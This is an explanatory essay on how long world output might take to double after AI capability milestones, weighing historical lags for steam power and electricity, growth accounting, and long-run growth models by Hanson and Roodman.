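# How long after AI capability milestones would world output double? The historical and current evidence on lags

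## What is being timed, and what doubling world output requires

The lag runs from the year artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a given capability to the year world output is twice what it was at that milestone. World output, or gross world product, is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It grows in most years and would eventually double without AI, so the question is how much sooner it would double with AI. Most of the outside evidence comes from earlier technologies. Steam power, electricity and computers each changed production across whole economies, but only after a delay that economic historians have tried to measure.

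### General-purpose technologies

Steam, electricity and computers belong to a class that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, named general-purpose technologies. Many sectors use such a technology as an input, it has room to keep improving, and its improvement makes research more productive in the sectors that use it. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) contrasts this with a better bread oven, which makes bakers more effective but does little for anyone else. The sectors that use a general-purpose technology have to do inventing of their own before most of the gains arrive, which explains much of the delay. Steam meant moving workers into factories, electricity meant rebuilding production lines, and computers meant reshaping how firms ran their offices. Economists use the term complementary investment for spending on the new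 layouts, processes, skills and software that a technology needs before it yields most of its gains.

A general purpose technology does not necessarily raise growth. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define these technologies by technological traits, such as a wide range of uses and the lack of any close substitute, and deliberately leave productivity out of the definition. They point out that only the earliest formal models implied that the arrival of such a technology must lead to a slowdown and then a surge.

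In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) separate inventions by how long they raise growth. The light bulb raised output per hour as workplaces adopted it. Once every workplace had one, the extra growth stopped, though output per hour stayed at its higher level. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it kept prompting new products and factory designs. The compound microscope made research more efficient, which can raise growth for as long as research continues. They conclude that generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images and other content from patterns in data) resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, and add that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

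### Five clocks

A lag is the number of years between a stated starting event and a stated economic effect. It means little until someone names both ends, and writers on technology choose among at least five events:

- the capability milestone, which is the first demonstration that a technology can do something, whatever it costs and whether or not anyone uses it;
- the first commercial use;
- the point at which half of the possible users have adopted it;
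- the period in which it makes its largest yearly contribution to growth;
- the year in which output reaches twice its starting level.

The measured lag for electricity depends heavily on the chosen start and end points. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, starts from the first commercial generating stations, which opened around 1880, and puts the main boost to American growth about 40 years later. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, start in 1894, their date for the opening of the Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant, and find that productivity growth began to rise after 1915, a lag of 21 years. Starting from a capability milestone, such as Michael Faraday's production of a current in 1831 by moving a magnet through a coil, would give a lag of nearly 90 years to the boom of the 1920s. Using household adoption as the end point would also give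 a longer lag than Jovanovic and Rousseau's, since the share of American households with electricity reached nearly 70 percent by 1929, well after they see productivity growth turning.

The starting date matters for AI too. A 40-year lag measured from the arrival of commercial power stations is comparable to a lag measured from the first paid AI service, and is not direct evidence about the lag after a laboratory result.

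### The arithmetic of doubling

At a constant growth rate g, output after T years is (1 + g)^T times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.34 |
| 4.7% | 15.1 years | 1.58 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.59 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 4.05 |
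| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Economists who write about AI often use "explosive growth" to mean growth of around 30 percent a year or more. The world economy is growing far more slowly. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1 percent for the year, down from 3.5 percent in 2025, and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). At 3.1 percent, output would double in 22.7 years, around 2049. The World Bank (2026) gave lower figures in June, with growth of 2.9 percent for 2025, 2.5 percent for 2026 and 2.8 percent for 2027. At 2.5 percent, doubling would take 28 years.

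Part of that gap comes from how the two institutions combine countries. The IMF's headline figure weights each country by its output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for local prices and so gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing economies. The World Bank uses market exchange rates, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also reports growth on that basis in a separate table. The two doubling times differ by five years for reasons unrelated to AI, so it matters which measure a forecaster is using.

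Both figures include some effects of AI. The IMF's economists think the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas in 2026, and their forecast assumes the boom will moderate. This offset comes largely from spending on chips and other equipment, which can raise output well before the equipment makes anyone more productive.

A forecast that world output will double within 25 years of some AI milestone hardly differs from a forecast of ordinary growth. Doubling in ten years requires growth of 7.2 percent a year for the whole decade, and doubling in five years requires 14.9 percent. Growth in one country also raises world output only in proportion to that country's share. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so if American output doubled overnight and nothing changed elsewhere, world output would rise by only about a quarter.

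### Growth accounting

To say how much of any growth came from a particular technology, economists use growth accounting, which splits the growth of output into parts:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + growth of TFP

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Statisticians estimate it by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from measured growth, so it includes errors in the other figures as well as better methods and organisation. For Britain between 1831 and 1873, Crafts gives output growth of 2.4 percent a year, of which capital accounts for 0.90 percentage points, labour for 0.75 and TFP for the remaining 0.75. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, which rises when workers have more capital to work with or when TFP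 grows.

The method extends to a single technology by treating its equipment as a separate kind of capital with its own, usually small, share of income. This explains much about delays, because a technology that starts from almost nothing can spread quickly for decades with barely any effect on national statistics. In Crafts's figures, British steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year in both 1800–30 and 1870–1910. In the earlier period, steam engines earned 0.4 percent of national income, and the extra horsepower added 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. In the later period, they earned 2.2 percent, and the extra horsepower added 0.09 points.

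Crafts cautions that such a calculation measures how much of past growth was associated with steam or computers, not how much growth would have occurred without them, since investors would have put some of the money into something else. His estimates also leave out spillovers, the gains that a technology brings to firms that neither make it nor pay for those gains. He thinks spillovers may have been considerable in the later nineteenth century.

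### Delay and size

How long an effect takes to arrive is separate from how large it is when it arrives, and the historical literature covers timing much more than size. Steam's effect was both late and small. Its contribution to British labour productivity growth peaked in 1850–70, about 80 years after James Watt's engine, when stationary engines and railways together added 0.38 percentage points a year.

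A short lag is, by itself, weak evidence that a doubling of world output is near, because the timing also depends on how much AI raises growth. If AI immediately added 0.38 percentage points to today's 3.1 percent growth rate, and hours worked followed their usual path, output would double in 20.3 years instead of 22.7. If AI instead had no effect for ten years and then raised growth to 10 percent, output would double in about 14 years, six years sooner than in the first case despite the longer lag.

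If AI produced a one-off gain of the light-bulb kind, eventually raising the level of world output by 20 percent, and growth then returned to 3.1 percent, output would double about six years early. Later doublings would take as long as they do now.

### What GDP leaves out

World output is the sum of countries' gross domestic product (GDP), which values most things at the price someone pays for them. A free search engine or chatbot therefore adds little to GDP beyond the advertising or paid subscriptions that support it, however much its users benefit. GDP also excludes unpaid housework. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite research arguing that electrical appliances freed women's time and helped more of them take paid work. The time saved added to GDP only when women used it for paid work.

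Better quality at the same price causes a related difficulty. Statisticians can adjust for it by estimating what buyers pay for each feature of a product, such as a computer's speed. The United States did this for computers while Britain still used traditional methods, and as a result American figures for 1989–94 showed computer prices falling 8.8 percentage points a year faster than British ones. Crafts estimates that the adjustment added a little less than 0.2 points a year to the measured contribution of computing to American productivity growth. That is about half of steam's 0.38, but adding 0.2 points to world growth of 3.1 percent would shorten the doubling time by little more than a year. Unless AI's unmeasured benefits are many times larger, they will not make the difference between output doubling in ten years and in twenty, though they could still matter a great deal to how well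 people live.

### A base rate from very few cases

A base rate is the frequency or typical timing of an event in a group of comparable past cases. Forecasters usually start from one before considering what is special about the current case. A car insurer can base premiums on the records of millions of drivers, but the usual comparison group for the economic effects of general-purpose technologies has three members, or four if railways are counted separately from steam.

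Scholars disagree even about which technologies qualify. According to Bekar and colleagues, some recognise only two or three since the industrial revolution, while others accept a much longer list. A table in Baily and colleagues lists sixteen, going back to the domestication of plants and including the three-masted sailing ship and lean production. Hardly any of the older entries have the growth statistics needed to measure a lag.

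Scholars also chose the cases in hindsight. Bekar and colleagues note that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no obvious moment of change in between. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. A forecaster at a similarly early stage could not have known which way either technology would go. Yet nobody includes fuel cells when averaging the lags, and leaving out such failures makes the record look more reliable than it was.

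The start dates also mark different stages in each technology's development. Crafts counts steam from Watt's engine, which improved on a design already used in mines, and electricity from commercial power stations. Computers are often dated from 1971, when Intel produced the chip that made the personal computer possible, although businesses had been running large computers for years. Jovanovic and Rousseau are more consistent. They date both electricity and computers from the year the technology reached about one percent of horsepower, or of the capital stock, in the median industry. They leave open whether one percent is the right figure.

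With so few observations, quite different estimates are plausible. The average lag suggests a wait of several decades, but the trend towards shorter lags suggests a much shorter one. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found a substantial lag for steam and electricity but not for computing, and for the same reason Kishtainy expects AI to affect productivity faster than its predecessors did. Yet Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) found that computers were spreading through American industry more slowly than electricity had, with a deeper productivity slowdown along the way, so whether lags are getting shorter depends on which lag is measured.

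AI may also belong in a different group from earlier general-purpose technologies. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, finds that those technologies transformed societies very gradually, but argues that AI could also turn out to be a revolutionary technology. Kishtainy is more inclined to keep the old comparison, because so much of the economy is physical and a machine that took it over would have to learn tasks such as cutting hair and poaching eggs. The historical cases cannot settle this, since none of them contains the event in question. Steam has the longest record, and Crafts concludes that its effect was never large enough to dominate British economic growth, let alone the world's.

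## Steam and electricity, 1769 to 1929

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Thomas Newcomen's engine, which had pumped water out of British mines since 1712, burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while Watt's burned 12.5. British manufacturers were still slow to adopt Watt's engine. Crafts relies on counts of engines and waterwheels by the historian J. W. Kanefsky, in which steam does not catch up with water until around 1830, 61 years after the patent. By then steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock.

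| Year | Steam power in Britain (horsepower) | Water power in Britain (horsepower) | Cost of one steam horsepower for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

The costs are not adjusted for inflation and apply to a textile mill near cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine. Steam power cost as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800, and water power remained good value in many trades for a long time. American manufacturers adopted steam even later. It became cheaper than water in most of the United States only in the 1850s and overtook water in total horsepower in the 1860s.

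Watt's design ran at low pressure. Engineers later realised that high-pressure steam would do the same work with much less coal, but it required boilers strong enough to hold it. Arthur Woolf pioneered such engines early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was so expensive that tin mines had good reason to save it. Textile mills had to wait for the Lancashire boiler of the early 1840s before high pressure paid. Physicists worked out why it saved fuel only around 1850, and engineers then put far more effort into raising it. Pressure in textile mills went from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900. Coal use fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour in the middle of the century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. (Crafts's paper prints the coal figures as pounds per year, an evident slip for pounds per hour.)

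Railways spread much faster. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, including the trunk routes, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 percent of a year's GDP. Stationary engines remained concentrated in a few trades. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

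### What steam added to growth

Crafts splits steam's contribution to labour productivity growth into two parts. One is capital deepening, the extra steam power behind each worker. The other is TFP growth in the supply of steam power itself, which appears as a fall in the real cost of a horsepower. To convert that fall into a share of national income, Crafts uses a measure that historians first applied to railways, the social saving:

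social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity in use at the later date

For 1870–1910 the calculation runs as follows.

1. In the prices of 1900, a steam horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. The real cost fell by 1.7 percent a year.
2. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower at the end of the period. Paying £3.9 less for each of them saved £37.67 million a year.
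3. That was 1.84 percent of GDP.
4. Spread over 40 years, it amounts to about 0.05 percent a year.

Adding the 0.09 points from capital deepening gives 0.14 points a year for stationary engines. Railways, which Crafts treats the same way, added another 0.07.

Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, points out that a social saving usually overstates the benefit because it assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price, when they would have bought less. Even with this overstatement, the estimates for the early years are small. G. N. von Tunzelmann, a historian of steam power, calculated that Great Britain's national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine.

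Crafts later revised some of his totals. The last column below shows the figures from his 2004 version, as reported in Crafts (2020), *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. All figures are percentage points a year of British labour productivity growth.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, 2003 working paper | Total, 2004 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
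| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The 1850–70 peak came mostly from railways. In the working paper's figures, stationary engines added slightly more after 1870 than before, and in industry alone the gain from capital deepening nearly doubled. Railways made their largest contribution 20 to 40 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, a short lag compared with that of Watt's engine. Investors had built the network quickly, and once the main routes existed there was less left to add. Using steam as a precedent therefore means combining a slow technology with a faster one that depended on it.

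The spillovers missing from these estimates probably mattered little before 1850. Von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into large industrial cities before the railways came. The missing spillovers could matter more after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, supplied smoother power and used less fuel, and may have helped manufacturers to work on a larger scale and closer together. Steamships also cut the cost of foreign trade. Including these effects would raise the later figures more than the earlier ones, which would strengthen the case for a long delay.

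Even at its peak, steam only modestly shortened the time British output took to double. At the growth rate of 1831–73, doubling took 29 years. Subtracting steam's entire contribution of 0.41 percentage points would lengthen that to 35 years, without allowing for other uses of the money invested in steam.

### Eighty years or a hundred

Crafts puts the lag from Watt's engine to steam's main boost to growth at about 80 years in the working paper, and at about a hundred years in the abstract of the published article. Both versions of the estimates place the peak between 1850 and 1870, which is 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent, so the two figures correspond to the start and end of the same period. The revised estimates also show a smaller drop after 1870, which may have made the longer figure seem more natural. A range of 80 to 100 years, from the patent to the largest yearly contribution,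 describes the evidence better than either number alone.

That range starts from an improved engine design. Newcomen's engine of 1712 is closer to a capability milestone, and counting from it gives a lag of roughly 140 to 160 years.

The time output took to double, which neither version measures, was much shorter. Crafts's working paper gives British growth rates of 0.6 percent a year until 1780 and 1.7 percent afterwards. At those rates, output reached twice its 1769 level around 1817. His 2020 estimates put the doubling a few years later. Steam was then adding 0.02 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, and its largest effect was still decades away. Output therefore doubled within about 50 years of the patent with almost no help from steam, so an invention may contribute very little to a doubling that follows it.

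### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Electric power also took a long time to have a measurable economic effect. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) recounts that Thomas Edison began selling electricity as a commodity in 1882 and that a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Yet *Computer and Dynamo*, by the economic historian Paul David (1989), suggests that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In David's account, the slow progress of electricity helps to explain why computers had done little for measured productivity by 1989.

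These shares are calculated from a table in Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, which gives the horsepower that drove machinery in American factories.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines and turbines | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
| 1919 | 53% | 41% | 3% |
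| 1929 | 78% | 18% | 1% |
| 1939 | 86% | 11% | 1% |

Internal combustion engines make up the rest. Electric motors supplied half of the power about 35 years after their first use in a factory. By then they had changed how power reached the machines but had not eliminated steam, since much of the electricity came from steam-driven generators, many of them inside the factories.

In a steam-driven factory, a single engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. More belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting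 and belts, which workers had to oil and tighten.

Manufacturers electrified this arrangement in three stages.

**One large motor.** At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, electricity from a dam upriver ran two motors in the basement. One turned the shafts for 1,200 looms and the other for 500. This made sense for a mill near cheap water power, or for a small firm that needed only a few horsepower. For a large factory that had to buy its electricity, a steam engine was usually cheaper in the early 1890s.

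**Group drive.** Next, manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting. Managers could now stop one department without stopping the others, and put departments in separate wings that a single long shaft could not easily have reached. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926.

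**Unit drive.** Finally, each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but Devine concludes that unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, while a shared motor needed only enough power for the group's average load.

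### Why the buildings had to change

Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But the fuel or electricity that drove machinery made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of a product, so this saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

The larger gains came from rearranging factories. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports, said in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent, and sometimes more, with no added space, machines or staff. These reports came from enthusiastic early users, so the average factory may have gained less. Devine gives several reasons for the gains. Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order the work required, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Overhead cranes could use the space that belts had filled. Machines ran at a steadier speed, and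 a breakdown stopped only one of them. Clear ceilings let in more light, and less oil and dust fell on the work. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

Most of this was impossible in an old factory. Its builders had stacked several floors around one engine because long shafts wasted, by various estimates, between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. They had also braced the walls to carry heavy overhead shafts. Putting a motor in the basement did not change the floors, the rows of machines or the route the materials took.

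David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how unit drive, which gave each machine its own electric motor, allowed firms to lay out production in a line on one level. The buildings could be lighter and cheaper, and materials moved through them faster and more reliably. Wiring was also easy to extend or reroute, so a firm could rearrange one department without shutting the rest of the plant. Firms therefore got most of the benefit only once they had both the motors and a building designed to use them, which in many cases meant a new building.

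### The surge of the 1920s

Productivity growth in American manufacturing then rose abruptly. TFP in the sector had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but David and Wright report that it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Trend growth in labour productivity rose from 1.5 percent a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1 percent in 1919–29. At the later rate, output per hour doubles in 14 years.

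Manufacturing output grew unusually fast relative to labor and capital in the 1920s. In the figures that Devine takes from the economist John Kendrick, output rose by 64 percent between 1919 and 1929, while total hours of work fell by 5 percent and capital grew by only 8 percent. In the previous decade, output had risen by 41 percent, hours by 25 percent and capital by 71 percent.

The gains were also widespread. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. The capital needed per unit of output had been rising in all 17 groups before the war, but it then fell in 15 of them.

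Even in the best decade on record for factory electrification, TFP grew much less in the private economy as a whole than in manufacturing. It rose by 76 percent in manufacturing, 41 percent in mining and 14 percent in farming. For the whole private economy, the increase was 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year.

National output did not double any faster either. Devine's table gives inflation-adjusted American gross national product, a measure close to GDP, at five-year intervals. Output doubled between 1890 and about 1907, when electric motors still supplied less than a quarter of factory power. Doubling from the 1920 level took until about 1942. A growing workforce contributed much to the earlier doubling, as hours worked in manufacturing rose by 81 percent between 1889 and 1909, and the Great Depression delayed the later one. Changes in population and demand affected the doubling time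 more than the productivity surge did.

### How much was due to electricity

David and Wright attribute the surge to both electricity and a change in the labour market, and they give the two equal attention. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had migrated to the United States. The war stopped most of that movement, and Congress then restricted it. The hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices in general, was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than it had been ten years earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and trying to keep them for longer.

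They argue that higher wages and electrification reinforced each other. Higher wages gave firms a reason to redesign jobs, and building new electric plants gave them the chance. An electrified production line was also easier to disrupt, which made reliable, experienced workers more valuable. Several other innovations spread in the same decade, including Henry Ford's assembly methods, automatic materials handling and continuous chemical processes. Some of these depended on electricity and others worked better with it, but all benefited from high investment in new plant.

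Their evidence for electricity's role comes from comparing industries. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, and this relationship strengthened over the decade. Industries that made better use of their capital also tended to make better use of their labour. If firms had only been replacing expensive workers with machines, output per hour would have risen while output per unit of capital fell. The observed pattern fits the explanation that layouts improved, although well-managed industries might have both electrified sooner and improved for other reasons.

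Real wages jumped in Britain between 1913 and 1924, as they did in the United States, but cheap electricity came later. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. Manufacturing TFP grew by 1.9 percent a year in 1924–37, against 0.6 percent before the First World War, and it grew faster after 1929 than between 1924 and 1929. The timing suggests that high wages were not enough without cheap power. By the end of the 1930s British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing, yet its TFP growth had never come close to 5 percent a year.

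David and Wright suggest that schools and management explain part of the difference. American employers could hire high-school graduates who read well and adapted to new routines, while in Britain the old apprenticeships were declining and nothing comparable had replaced them. British industry also suffered from an overvalued pound and the loss of export markets. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to know how much each factor mattered.

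Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015) challenge this view most directly in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They recalculated American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941, separating electrical equipment from other capital and including an estimate of its spillovers. Electrical capital accounted for 28 percent of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s, and its contribution varied more between industries than the rest of TFP growth did. They conclude that the gains looked uniform only because many unrelated improvements came at the same time. Large sectors such as wholesale and retail trade contributed much more to TFP growth than electrical machinery did.

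Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the quality of labour. Bakker and colleagues estimate that it improved by about 0.8 percent a year over the whole period, against Kendrick's 0.3 percent, because they count rising education within each occupation. Some of what earlier researchers credited to technology therefore came from better schooling, which fits with David and Wright's emphasis on hiring standards.

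The 28 percent may still be too low. Bakker and colleagues estimated spillovers by repeating an earlier analysis by David, which relates an industry's TFP growth to the growth of its electric motor power. This method misses any benefit that reached all industries equally, such as a general improvement in factory design that engineers learned from the first electrified plants. But the missed benefit would have to be large to make electricity the main cause. On current evidence, electricity was one substantial cause among several. If manufacturing TFP grew by about 5 percent a year, electricity's 28 percent share was 1.4 percentage points, far more than steam ever added to British growth, but only within manufacturing.

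The 40-year lag from the first generating stations to the productivity surge depended partly on when immigration stopped, wages rose and investment recovered. If those changes had come at a different time, electricity might have had its largest effect some years earlier or later.

### Four causes of delay

**Immature technology** explains more of the delay for steam than for electricity. Engineers took about 70 years after Watt's patent to produce a high-pressure boiler suited to an ordinary textile mill, and Crafts attributes this delay to the weak science of the time. Electric motors improved much faster. Before 1885 most supplied less than one horsepower. Nikola Tesla invented an alternating-current motor in 1888, and Westinghouse was selling it by 1892. It was cheaper and simpler than earlier motors, but its speed was hard to vary, which remained a drawback until factories began to use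 more specialised machines. Tool makers were slower to adapt. In 1901 they did not generally build machine tools for direct connection to a motor, and a 1928 textbook described only a trend towards making the motor part of the machine.

**Price** is hard to separate from immaturity for steam, because better engines made steam power cheaper. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell by about a third between 1830 and 1850 and by another 40 percent by 1870, and use grew rapidly as it fell. Costs have fallen faster for computers, and faster still for AI models. The price of electricity depended as much on how supply was organised as on invention. Steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper to run than small ones, but only for utilities with enough customers to keep them busy. Utilities merged, extended their networks and moved from municipal to state regulation. In 1909 factories still generated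 the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought it for 57 percent, and the rates they paid fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17.

**Old capital** was less of an obstacle to steam than to electricity. British mill owners kept adding water power where it was cheaper than steam, and its total capacity nearly doubled between 1800 and 1870. For electricity, David and Wright consider existing factories the largest obstacle before the 1920s, because owners had no reason to scrap a plant that still worked. Steam engines that drove American machinery directly had a capacity of 12.0 million horsepower in 1909 and still had 11.5 million in 1919, although the capacity of electric motors more than tripled in between. Direct steam capacity then fell to 6.9 million horsepower by 1929. A shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

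**Reorganisation** had little to do with the slow switch from water to steam, because a steam engine could turn the shafts that already drove the machines in a water-powered factory. Devine finds that steam required far smaller changes in factory design than electricity did. Steam did move workers into factories, as Kishtainy points out, but only in trades still based in homes and workshops. With electricity, most of the gain came from reorganisation, which took time to learn. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that owners may have struggled to imagine a factory in which everything had to adapt. Some utilities tried to speed up the learning. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them at no charge.

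The causes overlapped, so any division of the years is rough. Most of the wait between Watt's patent and steam's peak contribution was for better and cheaper engines, and railways and high-pressure engines then took two or three decades to spread. Electric motors were adequate by the mid-1890s, but cheap power from utilities was not widely available until about 20 years later. Old buildings and unfamiliar methods explain much of the remaining delay. Manufacturers had little reason to design plants around bought electricity until it was cheap, and they seldom built new plants until demand justified them. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave them the opportunity to build, and without it many firms would probably have kept running motors in buildings designed for steam.

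## The fastest doublings of output on record

The American productivity surge of the 1920s did not make national output double any faster, and steam contributed almost nothing to the doubling of British output after Watt's patent. The shortest doubling of world output on record, from any cause, took about 14 years, during the boom after the Second World War. A few countries have doubled their own output in six or seven years, and one very small country did so in less than two years.

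### World output since the year 1

Most long-run estimates of world output are based on those the economic historian Angus Maddison published in the OECD's *The World Economy*. In these estimates, population grew by a sixth between the years 1 and 1000, and income per person did not rise. From 1000 to 1820, population quadrupled and income per person rose by about half, so output grew roughly sixfold. Output then grew by an average of 1.6 percent a year until 1950. The OECD volume puts growth at 3.9 percent a year for 1950–98, with about 4.9 percent a year until 1973 and about 3 percent afterwards. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, extended the series to 2019 and found that output had doubled since 2000.

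| Period | Growth of world output | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | one-sixth in total | about 4,500 years |
| 1000–1820 | sixfold in total | about 320 years |
| 1820–1950 | 1.6% a year | 44 years |
| 1950–73 | 4.9% a year | 14.5 years |
| 1973–98 | 3.0% a year | 23 years |
| 2000–19 | twofold in total | 19 years |

The postwar boom had two sources that have since weakened. World population was growing by about 2 percent a year, which accounted for roughly two-fifths of the growth in output. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has halved since then. Western Europe and Japan were also rebuilding and adopting methods already in use in the United States, which they could do only once. If income per person grew as fast today as it did then, slower population growth would lengthen the doubling time to about 18 years.

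### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson explains the long acceleration as a few separate jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took a series of world output compiled by the economist Brad De Long, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and fitted curves to 54 data points covering two million years. Each curve, or growth mode, has a constant doubling time. In the version Hanson prefers, a new mode combines with the old one like this:

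total output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, the two modes are added together. A higher value makes the switch more abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value is 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which improved farming and employed workers no longer needed on farms.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the larger part |
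|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode doubled output more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it. Hanson calculates that another jump of similar size would make world output double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. That narrow range is based on only three past jumps, one of which starts from the growth of animal brains, not economic output. Hanson also tried adding up four modes, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but gives a next doubling time of anywhere between 18 days and four years.

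The predicted dates vary even more. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the preferred version puts the next mode in 1976 or 1996. The four-mode version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. In 2020, the preferred version gives industry the same weight as all the older modes combined, which implies that world output should have been growing by nearly 6 percent a year around then. The IMF puts growth in 2025 at 3.5 percent.

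### Roodman's accelerating curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single curve to the whole period since 10,000 BCE. At its core, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × output^B

Here s sets the general pace, and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If B is zero, growth is constant. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent and the next doubling takes only 68 percent as long. Intervals that keep shrinking in this way add up to a finite number of years, so the curve reaches infinity on a particular date:

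years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed since the late 1960s.

Roodman adds random shocks to his growth model, so a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects every century after it. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which is a close fit for a model with four parameters. The median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years.

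The model fits the last two centuries worst. When Roodman used only earlier data to predict each later point, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1960, output has been well below what the model predicts. Under the simple formula, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 for output to become infinite in 2047. With the 3.1 percent growth that the IMF expects for 2026, the same formula gives a date around 2085.

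Roodman does not expect output to become infinite on any date, because real innovations take time to adopt, though growth could still become extremely fast. Natural resources could also run short. When he added a depletable resource to a related simulation, the takeoff turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

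### How reliable the early figures are

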